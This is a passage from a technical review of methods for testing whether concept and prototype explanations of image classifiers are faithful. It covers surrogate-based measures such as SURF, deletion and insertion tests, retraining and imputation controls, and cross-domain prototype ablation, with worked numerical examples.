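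Small test sets make such figures unreliable. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ spans about 0.2. Results for single categories are even less reliable. For example, Xiao and colleagues report 2.38% accuracy on clipart sinks, which is what one correct answer in 42 would give.

Stanton and colleagues use a different baseline that would suit prototypes well. They train a second student on an independent teacher, then check whether the first student agrees with the first teacher more than the second student does. To apply this to prototypes, a researcher would train two DANN networks from different random starting points and fit a prototype classifier to each. If both classifiers agreed equally well with the first network, the agreement would come from their general accuracy, and the researcher would learn nothing specific to that network from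 the prototypes.

Two classifiers can choose the same label but assign very different probabilities. In the earlier three-class example, both chose the first class, but the prototype classifier also gave the second a substantial probability. Comparing the full distributions reveals such differences, and Xiao and colleagues' fidelity term already does this during training. Reporting its value for new target images alongside its value for source images would have measured faithfulness much more directly than accuracy does.

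The two domains need separate figures because a pooled average can hide a failure in one of them. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts California house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but only 28.9% in the bottom tenth. In the top tenth, the surrogate also predicted the true prices better than the network did, although it matched the network no more closely than in the middle range. The study used tabular data, but its lesson about averages also applies to images. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) uses separate columns for the surrogate's fit on the training data, its fit on shifted data, and the percentage drop, a format that would suit domain adaptation.

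### A surrogate simple enough to follow

A surrogate that is itself a large neural network may reproduce the model's outputs even from concepts that mean little to the user. Kumar and Ahuja therefore set three requirements in a paper accepted for CVPR 2026. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should use everything the explanation displays, including the importance of each concept. The error should cover all the classes, not just the predicted or the correct one.

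Their measure, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance and adds up the products. For class i with K concepts:

surrogate score for class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (strength of concept k in the image)

This is the same sum as in the motorcycle example, and nothing in it has to be learned.

The choice of a plain sum follows from how most classifiers end. The final layer holds one weight vector fᵢ for each class and computes the class score as the dot product of fᵢ with the image's feature vector h, plus a constant. Splitting fᵢ into its direction and its length gives:

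h · fᵢ = (h · fᵢ/‖fᵢ‖) × ‖fᵢ‖

The term in brackets is the strength of a concept that points in the direction of fᵢ, and the length ‖fᵢ‖ is that concept's importance. So the final layer already has the form of SURF's surrogate, with one concept per class.

SURF measures the error in two ways. The score error is the average absolute difference between the model's and the surrogate's class scores, over all N test images and C classes:

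score error = (1 / NC) × Σ |model's score − surrogate's score|

The distribution error applies the softmax function to both sets of scores and compares the resulting probabilities:

distribution error = (1 / 2N) × Σ |model's probability − surrogate's probability|

The distribution error runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one distribution into the other. In the three-class example, the absolute differences add up to 0.4, so the error is 0.2. The error is half the fidelity term that Xiao and colleagues minimise, and a researcher could compute it for their prototype classifier without changing the method.

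The score error and the distribution error compensate for each other's weaknesses. Class scores have no fixed scale, so a score error of 2 may be large for one network and small for another. Averaging over many classes also dilutes a mistake on the predicted class. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but softmax shrinks the differences among unlikely classes almost to nothing. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a surrogate that overstated all the scores by 5 would have a score error of 5 but a distribution error of zero.

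### Testing the measures with explanations of known quality

Measures of faithfulness are hard to evaluate because nobody has a set of real explanations whose faithfulness is known in advance. Kumar and Ahuja therefore construct explanations whose faithfulness ranking is certain. They use a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained to recognise the 101 object categories of the Caltech-101 dataset.

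The perfect explanation takes its concept and importance for each class from the final layer, as in the equation above. The half-random one keeps those concepts but uses a random importance between 0 and 1 for each. The fully random one also uses random concept directions. A sound measure should give zero error for the perfect explanation, more for the half-random one, and the most for the fully random one.

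Kumar and Ahuja ran this check on SURF and on two older measures, from the concept-extraction methods ICE and ConceptSHAP. Each cell below gives the share of images on which the surrogate's label matched the model's, followed by the distribution error. The results are averages over ten random draws. The ConceptSHAP row is for the version trained with its usual loss.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Fully random |
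|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. The middle result also shows that label agreement can reveal little. With random importances, the surrogate still picked the model's label for 97.5% of images, although its probabilities were almost as far off as those from a fully random explanation.

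For example, suppose the model gives "motorcycle" a score of 10 and each of 100 other classes a score of 0, which makes the probability of a motorcycle 99.5%. If a random importance shrinks the motorcycle score to 3, it is still the highest, so the label stays the same. But the probability of a motorcycle drops to about 17%, which gives a distribution error of about 0.83.

ICE fails because its measure never uses the importances. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) factorise a network's feature vectors into concepts, much as CRAFT later did. To test the result, they rebuild the feature vector from the concept strengths and pass it through the rest of the original network. They then report how often the label stays the same and the relative change in the correct class's score.

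When only the final layer remains, this procedure is a weighted sum as well. If the strengths are pₖ and the concept directions vₖ, the rebuilt vector is Σₖ pₖvₖ, and the final layer turns it into:

score for class i = Σₖ pₖ × (fᵢ · vₖ)

ICE's measure takes the weights fᵢ · vₖ from the network itself. It uses these correct importances in place of the ones shown to the user, so random importances still get a perfect result. The measure is useful for testing whether the concepts retain the information the network needs, but users also rely on the importances they are shown.

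The original ICE experiments were also lenient in how they measured label agreement. Zhang and colleagues fitted concepts to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately, but they considered only the top five classes as candidates when measuring agreement. This measure would not have detected a surrogate that badly overstated the score of a class outside those five.

ConceptSHAP comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Their completeness score asks how much of the model's accuracy survives when only the concept strengths are available:

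completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

To measure the accuracy from concepts, they train a small neural network with 500 hidden units that converts concept strengths back into features for the original model. Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, so a model and a surrogate that are each right on 60% of images have a completeness of 1 even if they give the same answer on only 20%.

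In the sanity check, the fully random explanation scored far better than the perfect one on ConceptSHAP's measure, on both figures in the table. The added network has about a million parameters to learn, so the result depends on how well that network trains as well as on the explanation. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ConceptSHAP. Kumar and Ahuja fed the added network one number at a time, because each class had a single concept, whereas Yeh and colleagues gave it the strengths of all concepts together. This difference could explain part of the poor result on the perfect explanation. It would not explain why the measure is insensitive to importances, since the completeness score doesn't use them.

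### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven ways of extracting concepts, with five concepts per class. They learned the concepts from training images and measured the errors on separate test images. The table gives their results for the Caltech-101 network.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Label agreement | Distribution error | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
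| Sparse autoencoder | small network with few active concepts | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | multi-dimensional subspaces from image segments | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | multi-dimensional subspaces | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | non-negative factorisation | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | non-negative factorisation | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | training for completeness | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
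| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the model. Four of them match the model's labels almost perfectly, but even the sparse autoencoder, which has the lowest distribution error, misplaces about a fifth of the probability.

The size of the error also depends heavily on the network, so a good score on one network is little assurance about another. The sparse autoencoder again had the lowest distribution error on two other networks, but the error was 0.226 on InceptionV3 and 0.567 on VGG11, where the surrogate matched the model's label for only 62.4% of images. For a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face, the surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average.

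Adding concepts doesn't reliably reduce the two errors. As the number of concepts grew, ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one of them. The sparse autoencoder improved and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off.

The worst scores in the table should be read with some caution, because SURF multiplies strengths by importances exactly as a method supplies them, and not all importances are meant as weights in a sum. CRAFT's, for instance, measure how sensitive the output is to each concept. As the motorcycle example shows, a wrong scale can produce a large distribution error by itself. But scale is probably not the whole problem. Kumar and Ahuja also report how well the surrogate preserves the ranking of the classes, which does not change if all the scores shrink by the same factor. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect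 match, CRAFT scored 0.068, ICE 0.093 and the sparse autoencoder 0.366. Treating importances as weights also matches how a user would probably read "wheel: 0.8, seat: 0.1", even if the numbers were meant differently.

SURF applies only to concepts in the final layer, where a weighted sum is the right form. Earlier in a network, concepts can combine in ways that no weighted sum reproduces. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example in which the output depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. A person who knew which concepts were present could work out the output, but SURF's surrogate could not, because it is a weighted sum. This matters for part-based explanations because they often use the grid of feature vectors from before the network pools it into a single vector and loses the locations.

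SURF also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the concepts. The perfect explanation in the sanity check attributes the class "motorcycle" to a single concept, the network's own direction for "motorcycle". This explanation has zero error, but a user learns nothing from it. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF with a separate interpretability study. They prefer SURF to deletion tests, which they consider unreliable because removing a concept can push the model into states it never normally enters.

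### From unfamiliar classes to an unfamiliar domain

Kumar and Ahuja attribute the poor scores partly to the fact that most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class, which is directly relevant to domain adaptation. To reproduce the full output for a photograph of a motorcycle, the surrogate must also compute a score for "bus" using concepts learned from buses. Those concepts describe the motorcycle's features badly, so the score is wrong. The problem is worse for ICE and CRAFT, whose non-negative factorisation makes the step from features to concept strengths non-linear. The sparse autoencoder, which did best, learns one set of concepts from all classes.

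Concepts learned from renderings could plausibly fail on photographs in the same way, even for the same class. Kumar and Ahuja did not test this, because their training and test images always came from the same collection. Whether the concepts fail also depends on how much the features change between the domains. Training with DANN should reduce the problem but might not remove it for every part.

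Work on language models gives the inference some indirect support. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study sparse autoencoders and similar methods, which learn a "dictionary" of concept directions from one kind of text. On a different kind of text, the model's internal activity tends to concentrate along other directions, which the dictionary covers less well. They prove that the avoidable part of the resulting loss is bounded above and below by multiples of the squared distance between the old and new directions. They also correct the dictionary by rotating it towards the new directions, using unlabelled examples of the new text. Engineers who adapt an image classifier also have unlabelled target images, so they could try the same correction, but it is untested on image classifiers.

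A cheap early warning is available from the reconstruction. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, work with CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and measure how much of an image's feature vector a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild:

unexplained share = ‖rebuilt vector − original vector‖² / ‖original vector − average vector‖²

When this share is high, they use the unmodified network instead of the autoencoder's concepts. The calculation needs no labels, so a researcher could run it on source and target images to check whether the concepts cover the target less well.

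Even when the unexplained share is low, the missing part of the vector may be the part that matters for the prediction. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that the features most useful for rebuilding a vector need not be those most useful for classifying the image. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, one CLIP network classified 56.64% of images correctly from its original features. With rebuilt features, its accuracy fell to between 30.56% and 39.49% in the three versions they list. On another dataset, some of the rebuilt features raised accuracy slightly, so the effect on accuracy is hard to predict from the reconstruction alone.

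A direct test would be to learn one set of concepts from source images and another from target images, then compute both SURF errors for each set on held-out photographs. If the source concepts had much larger errors, the explanation would be carrying over concepts that don't describe how the model handles photographs. If both sets had large errors, the problem would more likely be the extraction method.

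## Removing concepts to see whether the prediction depends on them

A weighted sum can reproduce a network's scores even if the network computes them differently. To find out whether the motorcycle score depends on the wheel concept, a researcher has to change that concept and measure the effect on the score. The simplest way is ablation, which removes the concept.

### Deletion and insertion curves

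The usual test runs as follows:

1. Rank the concepts by the importance the explanation gives them.
2. Set the most important concept to zero and run the rest of the network.
3. Record the class score, or the accuracy over many images.
4. Remove the next concept as well, and continue until none are left.
5. Summarise the curve by its area, and compare it with the area for concepts removed in random order.

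If the ranking is right, removing concepts in ranked order should make the score fall early. In the motorcycle example, the wheel, frame and seat contribute 3, 2 and 1 points. Removing them in that order takes the score from 6 to 3, then 1, then 0. The total losses after each step are 3, 5 and 6 points, which average 78% of the original score. In the reverse order, the losses are 1, 3 and 6 points, which average 56%. Random orders average 67%, so an average loss of 67% doesn't show that the prediction depends especially on the top-ranked concepts.

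An insertion curve starts with every concept at zero and restores them in order of importance. If the score is a plain sum of concept contributions, this adds no information to the deletion curve, because restoring a concept raises the score by exactly as much as removing it lowers it. The two curves can lead to different conclusions when concepts interact. Suppose a network gives the full motorcycle score whenever it detects either the front or the rear wheel. Removing only the front wheel doesn't change the score, but restoring it after both wheels have been removed brings back the full score.

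Two related measures use single points on these curves. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction weakens when the top few concepts are removed, and sufficiency is how much of the prediction remains when only those concepts are kept. In the example with two wheels, the front wheel is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

### Three places to remove a wheel

A researcher can remove the wheel from the pixels, for instance by covering it with a grey patch, and classify the photograph again. This tests the whole path from image to prediction, including the explanation's claim about where the wheel is. If the wheel concept responds as strongly as before, it was responding to something else in the image. But the patch also hides the tyre's texture and part of the vehicle's outline, so a lower motorcycle score might not be due to the wheel concept.

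Removing the wheel from the *concept representation* means leaving the photograph unchanged, setting the wheel's strength to zero in every cell of the grid, and running the later layers on the result. This tests whether those layers use the concept. The test can understate the network's reliance on wheels if a separate concept for spokes carries some of the same information.

The last option is to set the *classifier weight* between the wheel concept and the motorcycle class to zero. This tests only the final step of the calculation and can give a different result from removing the concept. Suppose the same photograph scores 5 for "bicycle", with 3 points from the wheel and 2 from the frame. Removing the wheel concept lowers the motorcycle score to 3 and the bicycle score to 2, so the prediction is still "motorcycle". Zeroing only the motorcycle's weight lowers the motorcycle score to 3 but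 leaves the bicycle score at 5, so the prediction changes to "bicycle".

### Keeping or removing a few named concepts

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better-controlled ablation tests. A concept bottleneck model must base its decision on a layer of named concepts. The one tested here is built on CLIP. One added layer turns an image into a strength for each named concept (4,751 concepts for ImageNet), and another turns each class name into strengths for the same concepts. For each class, the model multiplies the image's strength by the class's strength for every concept and adds up the five largest products. It then rescales the totals and picks the class with the highest.

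Shi and colleagues ranked the concepts in each image by their contribution. They then measured accuracy with only the top k concepts, and with everything except the top k. For comparison, they kept or removed k concepts chosen at random from those that had contributed positively. The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, where the unmodified model scored 81.74%.

| Change to the concepts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
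|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep top k | 47.44% | 70.73% | 79.16% | 81.72% |
| Keep random k | 18.34% | 36.15% | 54.91% | 76.42% |
| Remove top k | 59.91% | 31.62% | 12.87% | 3.86% |
| Remove random k | 74.51% | 62.48% | 47.80% | 22.08% |

The random control is demanding because, according to Shi and colleagues, a prediction typically depends on only about ten concepts, so a random choice often includes important ones. Removing three random contributing concepts lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points. Removing the top three lowered it by 35 points more, and only this additional drop is evidence for the ranking. On the CUB bird photographs, accuracy fell from 76.46% to 27.24% when three random concepts were removed and to 7.58% when the top three were removed.

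The result for keeping five concepts is much less informative. The model never uses more than five products per class, so keeping the top five for the predicted class preserves its total, and removing the other concepts cannot raise any other class's total. The prediction therefore cannot change, except through effects of rescaling. Accuracy was 81.72% on ImageNet, almost the original figure, and 76.46% on CUB, exactly the original figure.

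### Tests that cannot fail

A clearer case of an ablation that succeeds by construction comes from Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. Their method, EZPC, also turns CLIP's representations of images and class names into concept strengths and multiplies them, but it adds up the products for all the concepts. To test whether the explanations are faithful, they subtract the largest contributions from the class score:

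new score = old score − sum of the n largest contributions

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, removing one concept lowered the average score by 0.0306, removing three by 0.0816, five by 0.1263 and ten by 0.2256. Ozdemir and colleagues interpret the growing loss as evidence that the concepts cause the prediction. But the loss is by definition the sum of the subtracted contributions. It would grow in the same way for any sum with enough positive terms, even if the concept names were shuffled.

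They also report how often the predicted class changed. This is a real test because whether the prediction changes also depends on the other classes' scores. Subtracting the top ten contributions changed 845 of 5,000 predictions (16.9%), while removing ten random concepts changed 70 (1.4%).

This control is probably much weaker than the one in the bottleneck experiment. Ozdemir and colleagues report that an average image activates 490 of the 4,751 concepts, and the median image 190. If they drew the random concepts from the full list, a set of ten contained about one active concept on average. In that case, the comparison mainly shows that active concepts matter more than inactive ones. Drawing the random ten from the active concepts would have tested the ranking.

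The formula also selects the largest contributions separately for each class, so a concept can be removed from the score for "motorcycle" but remain in the score for "bicycle". Applying the formula therefore resembles changing the classifier weights.

Ozdemir and colleagues removed the concepts from EZPC's score, and EZPC only approximates CLIP, so their test doesn't establish their conclusion that CLIP itself uses these concepts to decide. The two models gave the same label for 92.92% of images, but they could have reached it in different ways. Testing CLIP would require removing a concept's direction from CLIP's own image vector and comparing the changed vector with the class names again.

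### Sums that can still surprise

An explanation can add up exactly to the class score and still fail a deletion test. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose explanations add up in this way. The model is an image classifier with a sparse autoencoder inserted, and its later layers use only the features the autoencoder reconstructs, so no information can bypass the concepts. This change lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

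The classifier consists of B-cos layers, whose units have no constant term. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, a unit computes:

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

With B above 1, the cosine factor shrinks the output when the input points in a different direction from w. For any one image, the factor is a fixed number, so the later layers together reduce to one weight for each concept at each location. Multiplying the concept strengths by these weights and adding the products gives the class score exactly.

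The weights depend on the image, though, and removing one concept changes the weights of the others. Take a unit with B = 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs of 3 and 4. The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Without the second input, the dot product is 1.8 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.08. The output falls by 3.92, although the second input's listed contribution was 3.2. The listed contributions don't determine the result of a deletion, so an explanation can fail this test.

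Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran the concept-removal test on eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They compared three ways of ranking the same concepts: FaCT's contributions, saliency (which uses the gradient of the score), and Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the score each concept causes when many concepts vary at random. Removing concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions made the class score and accuracy fall most steeply, especially when the autoencoder was early in the network.

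Some of FaCT's advantage over the ranking by Sobol indices may come from how coarsely the indices were estimated. CRAFT, which uses the same estimator for a handful of concepts, takes 32 sampling designs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used only four because, with 8,192 to 16,384 concepts, even four required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

They kept the set of concepts fixed because two sets can differ in size and in how evenly they share the importance, and either difference would affect the curves. *FACE* shows how much this matters. In it, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) extract concepts by non-negative factorisation, as CRAFT does, but add a penalty for changing the network's predictions:

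error = ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(original probabilities ‖ rebuilt probabilities)

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. With r concepts, the deletion score is:

deletion score = 1/(r + 1) × Σₖ (accuracy with all concepts − accuracy without the top k)

Bhusal and colleagues extracted 25 concepts for each of ten ImageNet classes and tested on 10,000 images that the network had classified correctly. For a ResNet-34 network, FACE had a deletion score of 0.891, against 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. The insertion scores were closer, at 0.969 for FACE, 0.932 for CRAFT and 0.908 for ICE.

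These scores improve when the evidence is concentrated in fewer concepts, as well as when the ranking is more accurate. Accuracy drops sharply at the first removal if one concept provides nearly all the evidence, but it can stay high through many removals if 25 concepts contribute equally, even when the explanation describes their importance perfectly. Bhusal and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all concepts are equally important and approaches 1 when a single concept dominates. In all six combinations of dataset and network they tested, FACE had the highest index and ICE the lowest, the same order as for the deletion scores.

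One of Bhusal and colleagues' checks suggests that the deletion score depends strongly on the factorisation. For the ImageNet class "golf", starting the factorisation from random numbers instead of a structured first guess lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.39, even though the classifier still recognised golf in the same way. The Gini index fell from 0.95 to 0.68, and the reconstruction also got worse. They do not report scores for removing concepts at random, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.891 comes from ranking the concepts well.

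The insertion score has a similar weakness, because the curve ends at the accuracy on the rebuilt features. For the class "train" in the COCO dataset, CRAFT's reconstruction preserved the correct label for only 40% of the images, so even a perfect ranking of the concepts could not have raised the end of the curve above that.

### What zero means to a network

Setting a concept to zero may not be equivalent to removing it from the image. ProtoPNet, for example, always finds a closest match for its wheel prototype, even in a picture of a boat. If the squared distance to that match is 1, the similarity is log 2, or about 0.69. A motorcycle without its wheel would then score 3.69, but setting the similarity to zero would give 3 and overstate the wheel's effect. It would be fairer to replace the similarity with its average in images known to lack wheels.

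The choice of zero also affects FACE's results on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, where the ResNet-34 deletion score was only 0.635. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the network relies on fewer features because it distinguishes just four classes. Part of the difference probably arises because the final layer receives the same input for every image once all concepts are zero, and so gives every image the same label. With four classes of equal size, that label is correct for a quarter of the images, so the deletion curve cannot end near zero.

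FaCT has a more serious version of the problem. When the autoencoder was placed early in the network, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts that were active in every image, and they suspect these concepts encode the average feature vector. Removing such a concept creates an internal state that no image produces, so the collapse is poor evidence about how the network handles ordinary images.

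They repeated the test with these concepts kept in place. The sudden collapse disappeared, but FaCT's contributions still produced steeper curves than saliency or Sobol indices. This makes the original result much more convincing, because FaCT's advantage did not depend on picking out a few concepts whose removal breaks the network.

Even a moderate change can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues strengthened the concepts that an object detector had found in each bird photograph, which raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%. When they shuffled which concepts were strengthened, accuracy fell to 53.54%, about 23 points below where it started. A drop of that size after removing a wheel would therefore not by itself show that the wheel mattered.

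### Retraining the network, or filling the gap

ROAR ("remove and retrain") is the best-known way to address the problem of off-distribution inputs. It deletes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test images, then trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network has been trained on images with these gaps, any remaining loss of accuracy should reflect missing information. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) summarises ROAR as showing that an ordinary deletion test conflates importance with the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

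A similar comparison by Shi and colleagues, using concepts, suggests how large the confusion can be. When they kept only the 50 highest-ranked of their 370 bird concepts, the existing model's accuracy fell from 76.46% to 10.10%. A model retrained with the same 50 concepts reached 38.62%, recovering 28.5 of the 66.4 points lost. With 2,000 of the 4,751 ImageNet concepts, the existing model was slightly more accurate than the retrained one (81.75% against 80.38%).

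However, retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the original network recognises motorcycles by their wheels, and a network trained on images without wheels learns to recognise them by their seats. Accuracy barely falls because the task can be done without the wheels, but an explanation that cited the wheels was still faithful to the original network. ROAR is therefore better at measuring what information the images contain than at checking an explanation of one classifier.

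Deleting a part can also reveal the class. Blacking out a motorcycle's wheels leaves two round holes, and a retrained network can learn that two round holes mean "motorcycle". The paper that introduced ROAD, a later method, showed that the shape of the deleted region leaks information about the class. ROAD keeps the original network and fills the deleted region with estimated values (imputation), which makes the region's outline harder to detect. But a very capable filling method might use the rest of the motorcycle to reconstruct the wheels.

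Concept masks can probably leak the correct answer in the same way. To label the concepts in an image, Shi and colleagues had the object detector search only for concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. When they removed all the other concepts from the image's representation, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, most likely because the choice of what to remove depended on the correct answer. They present the experiment as a diagnosis that needs annotations, not as a way to make predictions.

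They also tried a model whose training treated the unsearched concepts as unknown instead of absent. The same removal lowered its accuracy only from 81.44% to 80.86% but changed 30.63% of its predictions. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the removed concepts hardly mattered.

### Regenerating the input, or rendering it again

A more ambitious approach is to generate a new input that lacks the content but otherwise looks normal. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev do this for detectors that flag crimes and accidents in surveillance video. They work with feature vectors that CLIP extracts from the video, because the detectors take these as input instead of pixels. One model describes the video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, then regenerates the features, guided by this graph. The researchers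 regenerate the features again with part of the graph missing and compare the detector's scores for the two versions. Since both versions are regenerated, the distortion this introduces should largely cancel out.

If the generator's training rewarded large differences between the complete and reduced versions, the detector's score would change a great deal regardless of what the detector relied on. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore train the generator only to reconstruct the original features. They also compare removing all the chains that lead to an outcome with removing an equal number of random elements from the graph. Both removals shifted the features by about the same amount, but removing the chains changed the scores of all six detectors far more.

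The image experiments lack an important control for how much each removal shifts the representation. Shi and colleagues removed equal numbers of top-ranked and random concepts, but the top-ranked concepts tend to be the strongest, so removing them shifts the representation more.

The video result depends on a training term that pushes the graph encoder's summary of the complete graph away from its summary of the graph without outcome chains. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev left this term out, they could no longer distinguish the targeted removal from the random one. A null result from this method may therefore mean only that the encoder was not sensitive enough. They also warn that removing irrelevant events has almost no effect because the training enforces this, so the small effect is not evidence about the detectors.

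For the motorcycle, the method would regenerate the photograph's features with and without the wheel. The generator would have to leave out a single part, which is a finer edit than removing a chain of events from a video.

Synthetic images avoid the need for a generator. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created *FunnyBirds*, a collection of artificial birds for testing part-based explanations. A researcher can produce the same bird without its beak and leave everything else unchanged, so there is no hole to fill and no mask that could reveal the class. A beakless bird still differs from the training data if the network was trained only on complete birds, so the training images should include birds with missing parts. The artificial birds are also less realistic than photographs, so a network may process them differently. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite the birds as a controlled way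 to evaluate explanations, but for their own deletion test they removed concepts inside a network trained on photographs.

The same approach could work for VisDA's source images, which are rendered from 3D models. A researcher could delete a motorcycle's wheel from the 3D model and render the scene again. The photographs in the target domain would still need imputation or regeneration.

### Whether to abandon deletion tests

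Kumar and Ahuja prefer SURF to deletion tests because removing a concept can create abnormal internal states. Removing one of FaCT's always-active concepts is a clear example. FACE's results are another reason to distrust deletion tests, because a deletion score can more than double when only the factorisation changes.

A measure like SURF cannot distinguish a cause from something that reliably accompanies it. If every motorcycle in the test set has both a wheel and a headlamp, and the two concepts always have the same strength, attributing 3 points to the headlamp reproduces the scores exactly as well as attributing them to the wheel. Removing each concept in turn would show which one the network uses.

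Deletion is more useful in earlier layers, where concepts interact and it can reveal that an explanation is wrong. It adds little in the final layer, where SURF can be used instead, because the effect of deleting a concept there is mostly arithmetic.

The objection is therefore a good reason to disregard a deletion score reported on its own, but controlled comparisons are still worth making. Shi and colleagues' 35-point gap between removing the top three concepts and removing a random three is hard to explain unless the ranking identified concepts that matter to their model. A stricter test would compare removing the wheel with removing other active concepts that shift the feature vector by the same distance. If the motorcycle score fell equally in both cases, there would be no grounds for saying that the wheel mattered more than the other concepts.

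## Comparing a part's effect in the source and the target domain

An explanation that pairs a photographed wheel with a rendered one implies that the motorcycle score depends on the wheel concept in both domains. An ablation test on photographs can show this only for photographs. Xiao and colleagues tested both domains by removing the same prototypes in each and comparing how much accuracy fell.

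### One set of removals, two curves

They removed prototypes one at a time, starting with those most closely related to a class, by masking each prototype's weight in the prototype classifier. After each removal, they measured accuracy on source and target images. They plotted a curve for each domain and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the accuracy losses in the two domains. They reasoned that removing a prototype that holds knowledge useful in both domains should lower accuracy in both, so the curves should fall together.

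The test covers two of the twelve Office-Home tasks. Over all classes, accuracy in the source and target domains fell together, and Xiao and colleagues take the correlations to confirm that the prototypes carry transferred knowledge. For each task, they also show two classes with very different target accuracy.

| Class | Task | Target accuracy | Losses in the two domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | product pictures to clipart | 88.89% | very similar |
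| Sink | product pictures to clipart | 2.38% | contrasting, low correlation |
| Backpack | everyday photographs to product pictures | "high" | very similar |
| Computer | everyday photographs to product pictures | 21.88% | contrasting, low correlation |

They describe the correlations in words and give no coefficients. They conclude that enough knowledge transferred to the target domain for Flowers and Backpack, and that the contrasting curves for Sink and Computer explain the low accuracy on those classes. The conclusions for Flowers and Sink agree with their earlier comparison of patches by eye.

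### What the coefficient measures

Spearman's coefficient compares the order of the values in two sets and ignores their magnitudes. The table below gives a worked example with invented losses, in percentage points, for five removals. The largest loss in each domain has rank 1.

| Removal | Source loss | Target loss | Source rank | Target rank | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
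| 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With n removals and no ties, the coefficient is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

With only five removals, a coefficient of 0.9 is not significant at the usual 5% level. Five losses can be ordered in 120 ways. Five of these orders, the source order itself and the four that swap two neighbouring ranks, give a coefficient of at least 0.9. Another five give −0.9 or lower. If the target losses came in random order, a coefficient this far from zero would therefore occur in 10 of 120 cases, or about 8% of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant with five removals. With ten removals, the most that a class with ten prototypes allows, a coefficient of about 0.65 in either direction is enough.

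The correlation also depends on how the losses are counted. Xiao and colleagues correlate the performance drop "after each removing step", which could mean the additional loss from that step or the total loss so far. Totals can make almost any two curves agree, so correlating them would provide almost no evidence about whether the same prototypes matter in both domains. Suppose the target losses in the example were 2, 8, 1, 9 and 12 points. Their order is then the reverse of the source order, and the coefficient is −1. But the running totals are 10, 16, 36, 39 and 40 in the source and 2, 10, 11, 20 and 32 in the target. Both series rise at every step, so their coefficient is +1.

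### Why the curves might fall together anyway

Even when losses are counted step by step, similar curves are weak evidence of a shared part. Once a class has lost all ten prototypes, almost nothing in the classifier supports it, so its accuracy has to end near zero in both domains. If both curves also start high, as they do for Flowers, they will look alike unless they fall at very different steps.

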